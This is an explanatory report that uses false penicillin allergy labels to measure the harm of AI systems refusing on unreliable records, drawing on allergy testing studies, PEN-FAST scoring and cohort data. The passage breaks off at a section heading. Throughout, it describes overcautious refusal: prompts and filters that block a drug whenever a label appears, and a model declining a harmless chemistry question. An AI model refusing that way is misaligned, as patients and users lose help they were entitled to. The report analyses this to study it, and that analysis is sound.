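# The measurable harms of overcautious AI refusals based on unreliable records: the case of false penicillin allergy labels

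## Penicillin allergy labels, hard constraints and the two ways to be wrong

A penicillin allergy label is an entry in a medical record that lists the patient as allergic to penicillin, whether or not anyone has tested the allergy. Between 5% and 10% of patients have one. In *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital*, 179 of 2,890 screened inpatients (6.2%) reported a penicillin allergy. Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, put the share of hospital patients with a label closer to 10%, and estimate that fewer than one label in ten reflects a real, clinically significant allergy.

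Prescribing software compares each new drug order with the allergy entries in the patient's record and warns the prescriber or blocks the order when they match. An AI system that recommends or prescribes drugs also needs a rule for handling these entries. The simplest rule is never to prescribe penicillin when the record lists a penicillin allergy. This protects the minority of labeled patients who are allergic, but it denies the rest what is often the best drug. Researchers have measured both effects for decades, so the penicillin label is a good case for studying the harm an AI system's refusals cause when they depend on unreliable data.

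### Penicillins and the reactions people have to them

Penicillins are antibiotics that stop bacteria from building their cell walls. Human cells have no walls, which is largely why people tolerate the drugs well. Penicillins belong to the beta-lactams, a family that also includes the cephalosporins and is named for the four-atom ring its members share. Doctors use beta-lactams first against many common infections, including strep throat, ear infections and pneumonia, and surgeons use them to prevent wound infections. Many penicillins are also narrow-spectrum, meaning they kill only a limited range of bacteria.

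In an immediate penicillin allergy, the immune system has responded to an earlier exposure by making IgE antibodies that recognise the drug. These attach to mast cells in the skin, airways and gut. The next dose binds to the antibodies, and the cells release histamine and other chemicals, usually within an hour. The patient may develop hives, a swollen face or throat, or a wheeze. Anaphylaxis, the severe form, can kill within minutes, although prompt adrenaline usually reverses it. Under the World Allergy Organization criteria, which *Evaluation of drug provocation tests without prior skin testing in children* applies, doctors diagnose anaphylaxis when exposure causes sudden low blood pressure, narrowed airways or swelling of the larynx. They also diagnose it when skin symptoms appear suddenly along with breathing trouble, low blood pressure or persistent gut symptoms.

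Even a true allergy may not last as long as the label or extend to every drug the label rules out. About 80% of people with an IgE-mediated penicillin allergy lose it after ten years, according to *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*. Beta-lactams share a ring but have different side chains, and the antibodies often recognise the side chain rather than the ring. *Treatment of infective endocarditis caused by Enterococcus faecalis* cites a series of 920 patients with immediate allergies in which 42.1% reacted selectively to aminopenicillins, the subgroup that includes amoxicillin.

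Much of what people record as penicillin allergy has nothing to do with IgE. Diarrhoea and nausea are side effects of the drug's action on gut bacteria, and anyone can get them. Rashes are harder to interpret, because children often get them from the viral infection that prompted the prescription. In *De-Labelling Penicillin Allergies in the Paediatric Emergency Department*, Hibberd, Karageorgos and colleagues (2025) attribute 95% of the antibiotic-related rashes seen in young children in emergency departments to a virus, or to an interaction between virus and drug. Some delayed rashes are real immune reactions, but T cells cause them rather than IgE, and most are mild.

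A very small group of delayed reactions is dangerous. In Stevens–Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin blisters and detaches. In DRESS (drug reaction with eosinophilia and systemic symptoms), a rash comes with fever and inflamed organs. These reactions begin days or weeks after the first dose and can be fatal. A patient who has had one should never take the drug again, even as a test dose.

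### What the substitute drugs favour

Prescribers who cannot use penicillin usually substitute vancomycin, fluoroquinolones or clindamycin, according to Elkhalifa and colleagues. Some of these antibiotics are more toxic than penicillin, and several are broad-spectrum, so they also kill harmless bacteria.

*Clostridioides difficile*, or *C. difficile*, is a gut bacterium whose toxins cause diarrhoea and, in severe cases, life-threatening inflammation of the colon. In a healthy gut, other bacteria limit its growth by competing with it for food and space. An antibiotic that kills those bacteria lets *C. difficile* multiply, and its spores survive both the drug and ordinary cleaning, so it spreads easily on hospital wards. Penicillins can cause this too, but clindamycin and the fluoroquinolones carry a higher risk.

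MRSA stands for methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Ordinary *S. aureus* lives harmlessly in the nose or on the skin of many people but causes wound, bone and bloodstream infections when it gets inside the body. MRSA strains build their cell walls with an altered enzyme that most beta-lactams cannot block. Broad-spectrum drugs help MRSA by killing the susceptible bacteria that would otherwise occupy the same skin.

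Antibiotic resistance arises when bacteria acquire a heritable ability to survive a drug, by mutation or by taking up genes from other bacteria. Every course of antibiotics selects for resistant bacteria. A broad-spectrum course does so across many species at once, including those that had no part in the infection, and the resistant strains can spread to other people. A broad-spectrum antibiotic given in place of penicillin can therefore harm patients who never took it.

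### One label, from a rash to a blocked prescription

In an invented but ordinary case, a doctor prescribes amoxicillin for a sixteen-month-old girl with an ear infection. On the second day she develops flat red spots. Her parents phone the clinic, someone advises them to stop the drug, and a nurse enters "penicillin: rash" in the allergy section of her record.

Each step matches the published pattern. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (Molloy, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites a multicentre study in which children acquired the label at a median age of 1.3 years. The 305 children in *Beyond delabeling* were older, with a median age of four when they reacted, but ear infection was again the most common reason for the prescription. Of these children, 98% had a rash, which typically appeared after two days.

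The entry then stays in the patient's record. Most record systems make the details of the reaction optional, and Molloy and colleagues report that 30–50% of allergy labels lack the information a clinician needs to judge the risk. Removing a label is also unreliable. In one study they cite, 28% of patients who had passed an oral challenge (a supervised dose of penicillin by mouth) still had the label afterwards. Deleted labels can also return when hospitals exchange records.

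Fifty years later, the girl is a woman in hospital with pneumonia. Her doctor orders amoxicillin, but the software finds the allergy entry and interrupts the order, so she receives a fluoroquinolone instead. She does not remember the rash, and nobody on the ward knows what it looked like.

Her doctor cannot assume that the label is harmless. Of the 179 labelled patients in the German hospital study, 108 described a rash or hives, 24 described reactions that did not involve the immune system and another 24 could not say what had happened. But 16 reported swelling of the airways or bronchospasm, and 10 reported low blood pressure or collapse. An entry that lists only "penicillin" could refer to any of these.

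### How software blocks the drug

A soft alert is a warning that the prescriber can override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how these alerts work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The alert pauses the order, and the prescriber either accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason. It appears when the drug matches the recorded allergen exactly or shares a drug class or cross-sensitivity group with it, so a penicillin label can delay an order for a cephalosporin.

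*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines a hard stop as a block on a potentially dangerous order that may be lifted only after significant action, such as consulting a pharmacist. Hard stops for allergies are uncommon. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 13 of 14 hospital systems let users override allergy alerts. Abu Esba and colleagues' own Saudi hospital network built something close to a hard stop, which requires a second prescriber to co-sign an order for a drug if the record shows a severe reaction to that same drug.

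With language models, the block can be a sentence in the prompt. In the system described in *Trust but Verify* (2026), an auditing component compiles a list of "Banned" drugs, and the prompt instructs the medical model to exclude them and either find a safe alternative or state that none exists. If a designer added allergy records to such a list, the model would be told to exclude a drug whether the label dated from infancy or from anaphylaxis last week.

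A filter works on the output instead. *Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model for Automatic Pediatric Dental Record Understanding* (2025) describes a model that proposes an antibiotic and a function that scores the proposal as a weighted sum:

safety = ω₁ × dose score + ω₂ × allergy score + ω₃ × interaction score

Proposals that score below a threshold τ go back for regeneration. If each score runs from 0 to 1 and ω₁ + ω₃ is smaller than τ, a drug that scores zero on allergy can never pass, whatever its other scores. With a lower threshold, it could pass if its other scores were high enough.

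Software that acts on its own needs similar checks on its actions. One example is Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah under a state pilot. According to the company's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the system screens allergies against a drug database and passes any flagged case to a physician. The pilot excludes short-course antibiotics, so the penicillin question does not arise.

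A hard constraint is a rule that a system may not break whatever the expected benefit. The term is used in AI safety documents such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave. Its seven hard constraints cover such things as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. None concerns medicines, but "Never prescribe penicillin if an allergy is recorded" has the same form. Anthropic intends its constraints to apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that an action falls into a forbidden category, and leaves uncertain cases to judgement. A penicillin label with no further detail would not meet that standard, because the chance that the patient is really allergic is about one in ten or less. However, *Claude's Constitution* also accepts that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even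 if only one requester in a million would misuse the help, so the decision must also take into account how much harm could come from giving penicillin and from withholding it.

### Four outcomes

A label is either true or false, and the patient either gets penicillin or does not.

| | Penicillin refused | Penicillin given |
|---|---|---|
| **True label** (the patient is allergic) | Correct refusal: the patient avoids a reaction but bears the risks of the substitute | Under-refusal: the patient may have a reaction, possibly anaphylaxis |
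| **False label** (the patient can take penicillin) | Over-refusal: the patient bears the risks of the substitute and gains nothing | Correct prescription: the patient gets the recommended drug |

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking an action that would have been safe and useful. Under-refusal means allowing or taking an action that the system should have refused. An absolute rule against giving penicillin to labelled patients, if it works as intended, prevents every under-refusal among them, but it also turns every false label into an over-refusal whenever penicillin is the drug of choice.

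The rule does not protect a truly allergic patient if the record the prescriber sees has no allergy entry. A missing label leads to under-refusal however strict the constraint is. AI agents face this risk in practice because they often work from partial data. In its review of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists allergy documentation among the information that a full health record may contain but the pharmacy dispensing record does not reliably include.

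Software can also overlook an allergy label. In *RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendations, two language models chose drugs from the patient's allergy list in 137 cases. Repeating the list at the end of the prompt removed the error in 117 of them. Some of the 137 may not have been under-refusals in the sense of the table, because the test scores the model against the record and some of those patients may well have tolerated the drug. The grading rule in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) has the same problem, because it counts amoxicillin for a patient with a listed penicillin allergy as an oversight. Developers who train or select models on such scores reward them for following the label, whether or not it is correct.

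The refusals discussed so far start from an entry in a record, whereas the more familiar kind of AI over-refusal starts from the wording of a request. For example, someone asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, and the model declines, although most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid judging requests harmful by their superficial features in this way, and a better reading of the request can correct the mistake. Rereading doesn't help with a record-based refusal, because an order for amoxicillin is already clear. The doubt is about something that happened to the patient decades ago, and resolving it takes a history, evidence of later doses or a test.

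Refusing a drug on the basis of a record also differs from refusing to answer a question, because the patient still needs treatment. Anthropic notes that refusal always satisfies Claude's hard constraints, but warns that overcautious refusal has serious downsides. In the chemicals example, the downside is an unanswered question. If software refuses penicillin to a patient with pneumonia, someone will treat the pneumonia with something else. Refusing penicillin therefore means, in practice, choosing the substitute, along with its chance of failing, its side effects and its contribution to *C. difficile* and resistance. Scoring the refusal as zero risk ignores these harms. The proper comparison weighs the chance and severity of an allergic reaction against the extra harm the substitute does.

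### Why one error is easier to see

Prescribers and designers rarely make that comparison from experience, because they mostly see one side of it. An immediate reaction starts within an hour or so of the dose, often in front of the person who gave it, and any investigator can find the allergy entry in the chart. The woman with pneumonia might develop *C. difficile* three weeks after her fluoroquinolone, at home or in a different hospital. Her new doctors would probably blame recent antibiotics, correctly, without asking why she had received a fluoroquinolone. Even if they asked, they could not be sure that amoxicillin would have prevented the infection. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing large groups of patients with and without labels.

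Elkhalifa and colleagues describe the harm to wrongly labelled patients as common, continuing and invisible, and the harm from missed allergies as rare but "acutely visible". Parents in the research that Hibberd and colleagues review did not notice the first harm either, and saw no problem or inconvenience in their child taking alternatives to penicillin.

Institutions respond to the harms they can see. The Saudi co-signature rule followed a root-cause analysis of a single serious incident, in which a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse each bypassed an allergy alert and a patient was harmed. The rule's designers tried to limit over-refusal by applying it only to severe reactions and exact drug matches. But no *C. difficile* case would have prompted a comparable inquiry into the allergy label that led to it.

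The reporting rules for Utah's pilot similarly address harm from renewals more directly than harm from denials. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) requires Doctronic to count the renewals its AI denies and to report how often physicians agree with the denials they review, which is more than most hospitals do for blocked penicillin orders. However, its specific duty to report adverse health outcomes covers those "resulting from a renewal" and does not mention denials. The state could still learn of harm that follows a denial through a user's complaint or the company's final report, which must include any incidents of harm to users. According to state data cited by Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, but that count alone doesn't show how many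 of the others were over-refusals.

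## Allergy testing studies: how often the label is wrong

The estimate that fewer than one in ten penicillin allergy labels is correct comes from studies that tested labelled patients. The exact share depends on who comes forward for testing and on whether researchers count a mild rash two days after testing as an allergy.

### How clinicians test a label

Testing starts with the patient's history. The assessor asks which drug the patient took, what happened, how soon after the dose, how long ago, and whether the patient has taken a penicillin since. Sometimes the answers are enough to remove the label. In *De-Labeling of Penicillin Allergy in the Emergency Department* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists at a Los Angeles veterans' hospital assessed 144 labelled patients and removed 41 labels without giving any drug. They did so when the reaction was only a side effect such as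 nausea, or when the patient denied having an allergy or did not know what the allergy was. Not knowing is a weak reason to remove a label, because someone who has forgotten a reaction may still have had one.

A skin test detects IgE antibodies. The clinician pricks the skin through a drop of dilute penicillin and, if nothing happens, injects a little more just under the surface. An itchy weal within about 15 minutes suggests an immediate allergy. Delayed reactions take longer to appear, so the test misses them, along with some immediate allergies. *Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling* reports on 58 tested patients, four of whom were allergic. Skin tests identified two. The other two tested negative and then reacted to 50 mg of amoxicillin, one with hives and the other with a cough and wheeze.

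An oral challenge usually uses amoxicillin, and staff watch the patient for an hour or so. One dose can miss a delayed reaction, so some hospitals continue the drug for three to five days, as *Heterogeneity in direct oral penicillin challenge protocols in penicillin allergy de-labelling* describes. A longer course catches more delayed rashes, but it also gives unrelated rashes and stomach upsets more time to appear and be mistaken for an allergy. It is still unclear whether a longer course is better than a single dose, according to *Prolonged versus single dose in penicillin oral challenge testing*, the protocol for a trial comparing the two. Patients whose records list Stevens–Johnson syndrome or a similar reaction can't be given test doses, so their labels stay untested even when the original diagnosis was doubtful.

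### What happened when labelled patients took penicillin

The largest pooled figure comes from a meta-analysis that Chen and colleagues cite, in which at least 94% of more than 5,000 people with a reported penicillin allergy tolerated a challenge. *A multicentre observational study to investigate feasibility of a direct oral penicillin challenge* (Krishna, Bhogal and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the results of what appears to be the same review, covering 23 studies and 5,056 labels. Clinicians removed the label from 97% of patients who went straight to an oral challenge and from 86% of those who had a skin test first, probably because people with milder histories more often skipped the skin test.

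Krishna and colleagues' own study, SPACE, shows how much selection takes place before anyone is given the drug. At three English hospital trusts, research nurses and pharmacists who were not allergy specialists screened 2,257 adults with a label. They ruled out 1,203, mostly because the patients were unstable, had other medical problems or could not consent. They could not approach about 400 more, and 373 of the 643 they did approach declined. They assessed the risk of 259 patients, classing 155 as low risk and 104 as high risk. Eventually 126 people took amoxicillin and 122 lost their labels, which is 97% of those who took it but only 5% of those screened.

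Nobody in SPACE had a serious allergic reaction, and three had mild delayed skin reactions. At least one of the four people who kept their labels did so because stomach side effects stopped them from finishing the three-day course, so a failed challenge does not always mean the person is allergic.

Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge*, tested whether low-risk patients need a skin test before an oral challenge. In their PALACE trial, six specialist centres in Australia, Canada and the United States randomly assigned 382 adults either to an immediate oral challenge or to a skin test followed by the challenge. The main outcome was a physician-confirmed allergic reaction within an hour of the oral dose. The investigators would accept the direct challenge as no worse if the confidence interval ruled out a reaction rate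 more than 5 percentage points higher than in the skin-test group.

One of 187 patients reacted in the direct group and one of 190 in the skin-test group. The difference was close to zero, with an upper limit of 1.24 percentage points. Both reactions were mild, affected only the skin and cleared after one dose of antihistamine, according to *The PALACE Trial*, a review on the emergency medicine site REBEL EM.

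By day five, the investigators had recorded nine immune-mediated events in the direct group and ten in the other, or about five per hundred patients. None was serious, and no one in the trial had anaphylaxis. The trial therefore supports a true-allergy rate of roughly 0.5% if only immediate reactions count and roughly 5% if mild delayed ones count too.

A study of this size cannot measure a rate that low. If none of *n* patients has a serious reaction, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For PALACE's 377 analysed patients, that is 0.8%, or one in 125. Krishna and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 1,202 low-risk patients, also without a serious reaction, which lowers the limit to about one in 400. *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* (Olans, Witt and colleagues, 2025) reports no deaths or serious complications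 among more than 2,000 labelled patients who received beta-lactams after risk screening. That would put the limit near one in 670, but for beta-lactams as a group, not penicillin alone.

### Three questions that estimate the risk

Copaescu and colleagues used PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule for adults who report a penicillin allergy, to select low-risk patients. "PEN" stands for the reported allergy, and the other letters stand for the rule's questions.

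| Letters | Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|---|
| **F** | Did the reaction happen five years ago or less? | 2 |
| **A** or **S** | Was it anaphylaxis or angioedema (deep swelling, often of the face or throat), or a severe skin reaction? | 2 |
| **T** | Did the reaction need treatment? | 1 |

*Drug allergy*, a clinical review, puts the chance of a positive allergy test at under 1% for a score of 0, about 5% for 1 or 2, about 20% for 3, and about 50% for 4 or 5. Scores below 3 count as low risk.

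The invented woman with pneumonia, whose record reads "penicillin: rash", had her reaction about fifty years ago, so she gets no points for F. She gets none for A or S either, assuming the nurse would have written something stronger than "rash" for anaphylaxis or blistering skin. She does not know whether anyone treated the rash, which scores 1 according to *Assessing delayed penicillin hypersensitivity using the PENFAST+ score*. Her total is 1, and her chance of a positive test is about 5%. If an older sister remembers that the spots faded without treatment, the score drops to 0 and the chance to under 1%. If her throat had swollen three years ago and a paramedic had given her adrenaline, she would score 5 and her chance would be about 50%.

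According to Cutrell's *Looking to Supercharge your Penicillin Delabeling Program?*, Jason Trubiano and colleagues derived the PEN-FAST rule from 622 patients at two Australian hospitals. All of them reported a penicillin allergy, and 58 (9.3%) tested positive, according to *Efficacy of the PEN-FAST score in a French cohort of patients*. *Penicillin-allergy delabelling resources for clinicians practicing in resource-limited settings* reports that 17 of the 460 patients in the low-risk group (3.7%) tested positive.

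Those 17 were also 29% of all allergic patients in the study. PEN-FAST looks very safe partly because true allergy is uncommon among labelled people. In one validation cohort of 80 patients, a third of whom were allergic, about 15% of those with low scores tested positive.

The area under the curve measures the rule's performance separately from this effect. It is the chance that a randomly chosen allergic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen tolerant one, with ties counted as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect rule 1. Cutrell reports 0.805 for the Australian data. Elkhalifa and colleagues cite an independent Asian cohort in which it was only 0.66, although low scorers there were still rarely allergic. A hospital serving such a population could still use a low score to choose candidates for a challenge, but the score would probably be worse at telling allergic patients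 from tolerant ones.

### From a label to a probability

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a penicillin allergy label. At the Australian rate, 93 of the 1,000 are allergic. If every allergic patient has a label, those 93 are the only allergic patients in the hospital, so a patient picked at random has a 0.9% chance of being allergic. A labeled patient has a 9.3% chance, which is ten times as high, but still has a 91% chance of tolerating penicillin. If some allergic patients have no label, the chance for a random patient is higher and the label raises it by a smaller factor.

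PEN-FAST then splits the labelled patients into two groups with quite different risks:

| Score | Allergic | Tolerant | Total | Chance of allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 27 | 712 | 739 | 3.7% |
| 3–5 | 66 | 195 | 261 | 25% |
| All labelled patients | 93 | 907 | 1,000 | 9.3% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the questions = odds before × (share of allergic patients with that score ÷ share of tolerant patients with that score)

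Before scoring, the odds of true allergy are 93 to 907, or 0.103. A low score changes the odds to 0.103 × (0.293 ÷ 0.785) = 0.038, a probability of 3.7%. A high score changes them to 0.103 × (0.707 ÷ 0.215) = 0.34, or 25%. Copaescu and colleagues put true allergy at fewer than 5% of labelled patients. With a starting probability of 5%, a low score gives 1.9% and a high score 15%. A hard constraint triggered by the label alone treats both groups the same, although most people could take the drug even in the high-scoring group.

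The patients in a testing study may not resemble the labelled patients on a ward. *Distribution of PEN-FAST scores across a large health system* (Hoffmann, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from seven Houston hospitals, where nurses asked the questions at admission. Of 13,121 labelled patients with usable answers, 78.6% scored below 3. Applying the Australian rates to that mix gives 0.786 × 3.7% + 0.214 × 25%, or about 8% truly allergic. This is only a rough check, because the rates and the scores come from different countries, but the result is close to that of a Canadian allergy clinic. *Validity of self-reported penicillin allergies* (Hoe and Liem, 2016) reports that skin tests and a five-day challenge there confirmed the allergy in 23 of 284 patients (8.1%).

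### What the record contains

Software can calculate a PEN-FAST score only if the allergy record contains the necessary information, and it usually doesn't. *Multifaceted implementation strategy to improve the evaluation of penicillin allergies* examined surgical patients' allergy records before and after a campaign to improve them. Before the campaign, 87% of 216 records listed a symptom, but only 7.9% indicated when the reaction happened, 2.8% mentioned whether the patient had taken penicillin again, and none described how the symptoms resolved. Compared with these results, Molloy and colleagues' figure of 30–50% for labels that lack enough detail to judge risk looks low. The campaign reached 171 staff and raised the share of records with a date or interval for the reaction to 25.8%.

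Asking the patient can help, but doesn't always. In Houston, nurses left 3,145 of 17,405 questionnaires incomplete, and another 1,139 patients could not answer any of the scoring questions. Even among the patients Hoffmann and colleagues kept in the analysis, about a fifth could not say whether their reaction had needed treatment.

Many record systems also have a field for the reaction's severity, and a designer might try to avoid over-refusal by enforcing only the labels flagged as high risk. *High-Risk Penicillin Reaction Flags in the Medical Record* (Novotny, Elmansy and colleagues, 2025) compared these flags with allergists' assessments of 230 patients at a US university clinic. The record flagged 107 patients as high risk, and the allergists agreed with that rating for one of them. Across all three risk levels, the record matched the allergists' assessment for 41.7% of patients. Cohen's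 kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.01.

Some of this gap may arise because the flags grade the severity of the original reaction, while the allergists' ratings, which relied on PEN-FAST, estimate the chance that the patient is allergic now. Most of the reactions were at least five years old, which lowers the chance of a current allergy but doesn't change how severe the original reaction was. But the allergists documented anaphylaxis in only five patients and angioedema in eight, so severe reactions can explain only a small part of the 107 flags. The record also listed anaphylaxis for ten patients, but the allergists confirmed it in only two of them and found three cases that the record had omitted.

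Novotny and colleagues also had test results for 119 of the patients. Of these, 118 tested negative, including 60 with a high-risk flag. The one patient who reacted had no such flag. Her skin test was negative, but she developed hives and nausea after 500 mg of amoxicillin and recovered after an injection of adrenaline. Blocking penicillin only for flagged patients would have denied it to 60 people who could take it, without protecting the patient who reacted.

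One positive result is too few to estimate how often the flags miss a true allergy. The patients were also not typical of a hospital ward, since 83% were women and about a third were pregnant. Still, the false alarms are reason enough to be cautious about any system that relies on recorded severity, as the Saudi co-signature rule does.

### Why false labels accumulate

A label can be correct when a nurse enters it and false ten years later. Over ten years, 80% of IgE-mediated penicillin allergies disappear, which at a steady rate is about 15% of the remaining ones each year, but the labels stay in the record. The 616 US veterans in *Temporal trends of inpatient oral penicillin challenges in a U.S. veteran cohort* had carried their labels for almost ten years on average before they were given an oral penicillin challenge.

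An old label can still be correct. Both patients who passed a skin test and then reacted to 50 mg of amoxicillin had had their original reactions more than thirty years earlier. *Beyond delabeling* found that children who reacted to the challenge had their first reaction a median of 30 months earlier, compared with 9 months for those who tolerated it, which is the opposite of the expected pattern. Only 17 children reacted and the study compared several possible predictors, so this difference may be chance. The intervals were also months rather than decades.

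Removing a false label requires assessing the patient, often with a test, and then remembering to edit the record. Molloy and colleagues describe a hospital where staff had updated only 51% of labels after allergy testing. An alert 24 hours after the test raised this to 67%. Adding a label is much easier. A nurse can add one from a patient's recollection, and Olans and colleagues point out that patients can add one themselves through online portals. Deleting a label at one hospital leaves it in place at others, so record exchanges can bring it back.

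Estimates of how often removed labels return vary widely. Molloy and colleagues cite studies in which 6.6–7.5% of delabelled patients got the label back. Olans and colleagues give a figure of 36–49% of delabelled inpatients within a year. Their article is a call for reform and takes that range from an earlier commentary, so the range probably shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

The benefit of testing depends heavily on whether staff remove the labels and whether the labels stay off. Suppose 100 patients pass a challenge. If staff fail to remove 28 of the labels, as happened in one study, and 36–49% of the deleted ones come back, only 37 to 46 patients are free of the label a year later. If staff miss 7% and another 7% return, about 86 patients are free of it.

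Labels also persist because patients believe them. In *Direct oral penicillin challenge in secondary care with low-risk patients*, Krishna, Jani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 43 low-risk SPACE patients, most of whom had accepted their label as valid and knew little about the harm it could do. In *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*, Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2024) telephoned 351 PALACE patients six months after their challenge. Twenty-three (6.6%) still called themselves allergic, and 34 (9.7%) were still avoiding penicillin. Five of the 23 had had no adverse event at any point.

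Most of these errors lead to more labels, so they do not cancel out as random noise would. Collecting more records does not help much either. If an AI system finds the same penicillin allergy in the files of four hospitals, all four entries may come from one nurse's note, and treating them as independent evidence would make the system much too confident. A record of a later amoxicillin course without a reaction is new evidence, but Olans and colleagues note that the standard alert does not display it.

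### The patients the studies left out

The main studies provide the least evidence about people who report past anaphylaxis, who have the most to lose from a wrong answer. Copaescu and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of drug-associated anaphylaxis from PALACE, and about 95% of their participants scored 0 or 1 on PEN-FAST. Krishna and colleagues did not challenge the 104 SPACE patients they classed as high risk. In Houston, by contrast, 19.4% of labelled patients reported anaphylaxis or angioedema. Few very old patients took part in SPACE, which screened 487 people aged 80 or over but enrolled only the 11 who agreed.

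*Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* begins to fill this gap. Pharmacists directed challenges for patients whose histories suggested a risk to their breathing, more than half of whom reported anaphylaxis or angioedema. The study concludes that a direct oral dose appears reasonably safe once ten years have passed since the original reaction. However, two people reacted to the challenge after more than thirty years, which is a reason to keep supervising it. One of them had needed adrenaline the first time, which gives a PEN-FAST score of 3 and a risk of about 20%, roughly twice the average for labelled patients.

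A challenge also differs from a course of treatment. Most PALACE patients took a single dose while well, whereas a patient with pneumonia takes several doses a day for days. In the six-month follow-up, 76 people reported taking a penicillin since the trial, and the investigators counted 11 immune-mediated reactions linked to these new courses, or about one for every seven people who took the drug. None was severe, but the information came from telephone interviews, and some of the rashes may have had other causes.

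## Cohort studies: what happens to patients who carry the label

Fewer than 0.1% of people with a penicillin allergy label ever take a test, according to *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* (Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues, 2018). Researchers estimate the harm to everyone else with cohort studies, which follow people with and without the label and compare what happens to them. Because labels aren't assigned at random, the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as worse health at the start. Such a difference can produce an association that looks like an effect of the label, a problem called confounding.

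### Infections in general practice

Blumenthal and colleagues searched British general practice records from 1995 to 2015 for adults whose doctor had recorded a penicillin allergy for the first time. They matched 64,141 of them by age, sex and date to 237,258 adults without the label who had recently been prescribed penicillin. People usually acquire the label while taking penicillin for an infection, so a comparison with the general public would have made labelled patients look prone to infection even if the label had no effect.

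Over the next six years or so, labelled patients received a third as many penicillin courses as the comparison group (248 per 1,000 people a year, compared with 751). Macrolides, the family that includes erythromycin, made up most of the difference, at 596 courses compared with 135. Labelled patients also received twice as many fluoroquinolone courses and roughly four times as many clindamycin courses, although clindamycin was rare in both groups.

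Labelled patients also developed more infections. The hazard ratios below compare rates of new cases, adjusted for other illnesses, earlier antibiotic use, doctor visits, hospital admissions and several other factors.

| | Cases per 100,000 labelled people a year | Cases per 100,000 unlabelled people a year | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted extra cases per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
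| MRSA | 115 | 64 | 1.69 (1.51–1.90) | 49 |
| *C. difficile* | 115 | 86 | 1.26 (1.12–1.40) | 27 |

In absolute terms, the 69% increase is one extra MRSA case a year for about every 2,000 labelled people. For *C. difficile*, the figure is one extra case a year for every 3,700. A doctor with 100 labelled patients would see one extra MRSA case about every twenty years. Some of the MRSA cases were people who carried the bacterium without being ill from it.

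West, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *'Warning: allergic to penicillin'*, did a similar study with the records of 2.3 million English adults. They used exact matching, comparing each labelled patient only with unlabelled patients in the same category on every listed factor, from age and smoking to nine chronic conditions. They found a match for 94% of the labelled group. Over one year, labelled patients had 1.90 times the risk of a new MRSA record, but the increase in *C. difficile* was small enough to be due to chance. Labelled patients were also 32% more likely to need a second class of antibiotic within 28 days of the first, which West and colleagues treat as a rough sign that the first drug had failed.

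### How much of the excess comes from the substitute drugs

If the label causes these infections, it must do so by changing how doctors treat the patient. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an association runs through a given route, in this case the prescribing of substitute antibiotics. It splits the total into two ratios:

direct effect = risk with the label but the usual drugs ÷ risk with no label and the usual drugs

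indirect effect = risk with the label and the substitutes ÷ risk with the label but the usual drugs

Nobody can observe how a labelled patient would have fared on the drugs she would have received without the label, so Blumenthal and colleagues estimated that risk with a statistical model. For MRSA they obtained a direct effect of 1.41 and an indirect effect of 1.36. The share of the excess that runs through the drugs is then

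direct × (indirect − 1) ÷ (direct × indirect − 1) = 1.41 × 0.36 ÷ 0.92 = 55%

For *C. difficile*, the two effects were 1.34 and 1.12, and the published share is 35%. Applying these shares to the extra cases in the table gives about 27 MRSA and 9 *C. difficile* cases a year per 100,000 labelled people, or one infection for every 2,700.

The pattern across drugs supports this route. Patients who took clindamycin had almost three times the risk of either MRSA or *C. difficile*, and those who took fluoroquinolones had 2.4 times the risk of MRSA and 1.7 times the risk of *C. difficile*. Penicillins showed no clear link with MRSA and were associated with only 18% more *C. difficile*, so replacing them with these drugs increases the net risk.

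The exact percentages are less certain. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the choice of drug and the infection. But someone who keeps getting infections takes more fluoroquinolones and also spends more time in hospitals where MRSA spreads, which would inflate the share attributed to the drugs. General practice records also leave out antibiotics given in hospital, which would shrink that share. The results for *C. difficile* are also inconsistent. Multiplying the direct and indirect effects should give the total effect, which should be the same whichever drugs the model includes. The product is 1.50 when the model includes all the substitutes and 1.32 when it includes only fluoroquinolones, while the total effect in the main analysis was 1.26.

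The other 45% of the MRSA excess is either treatment that the records missed or confounding, because an allergy entry has no obvious way to cause MRSA except through treatment.

### Hospital stays, pneumonia and surgery

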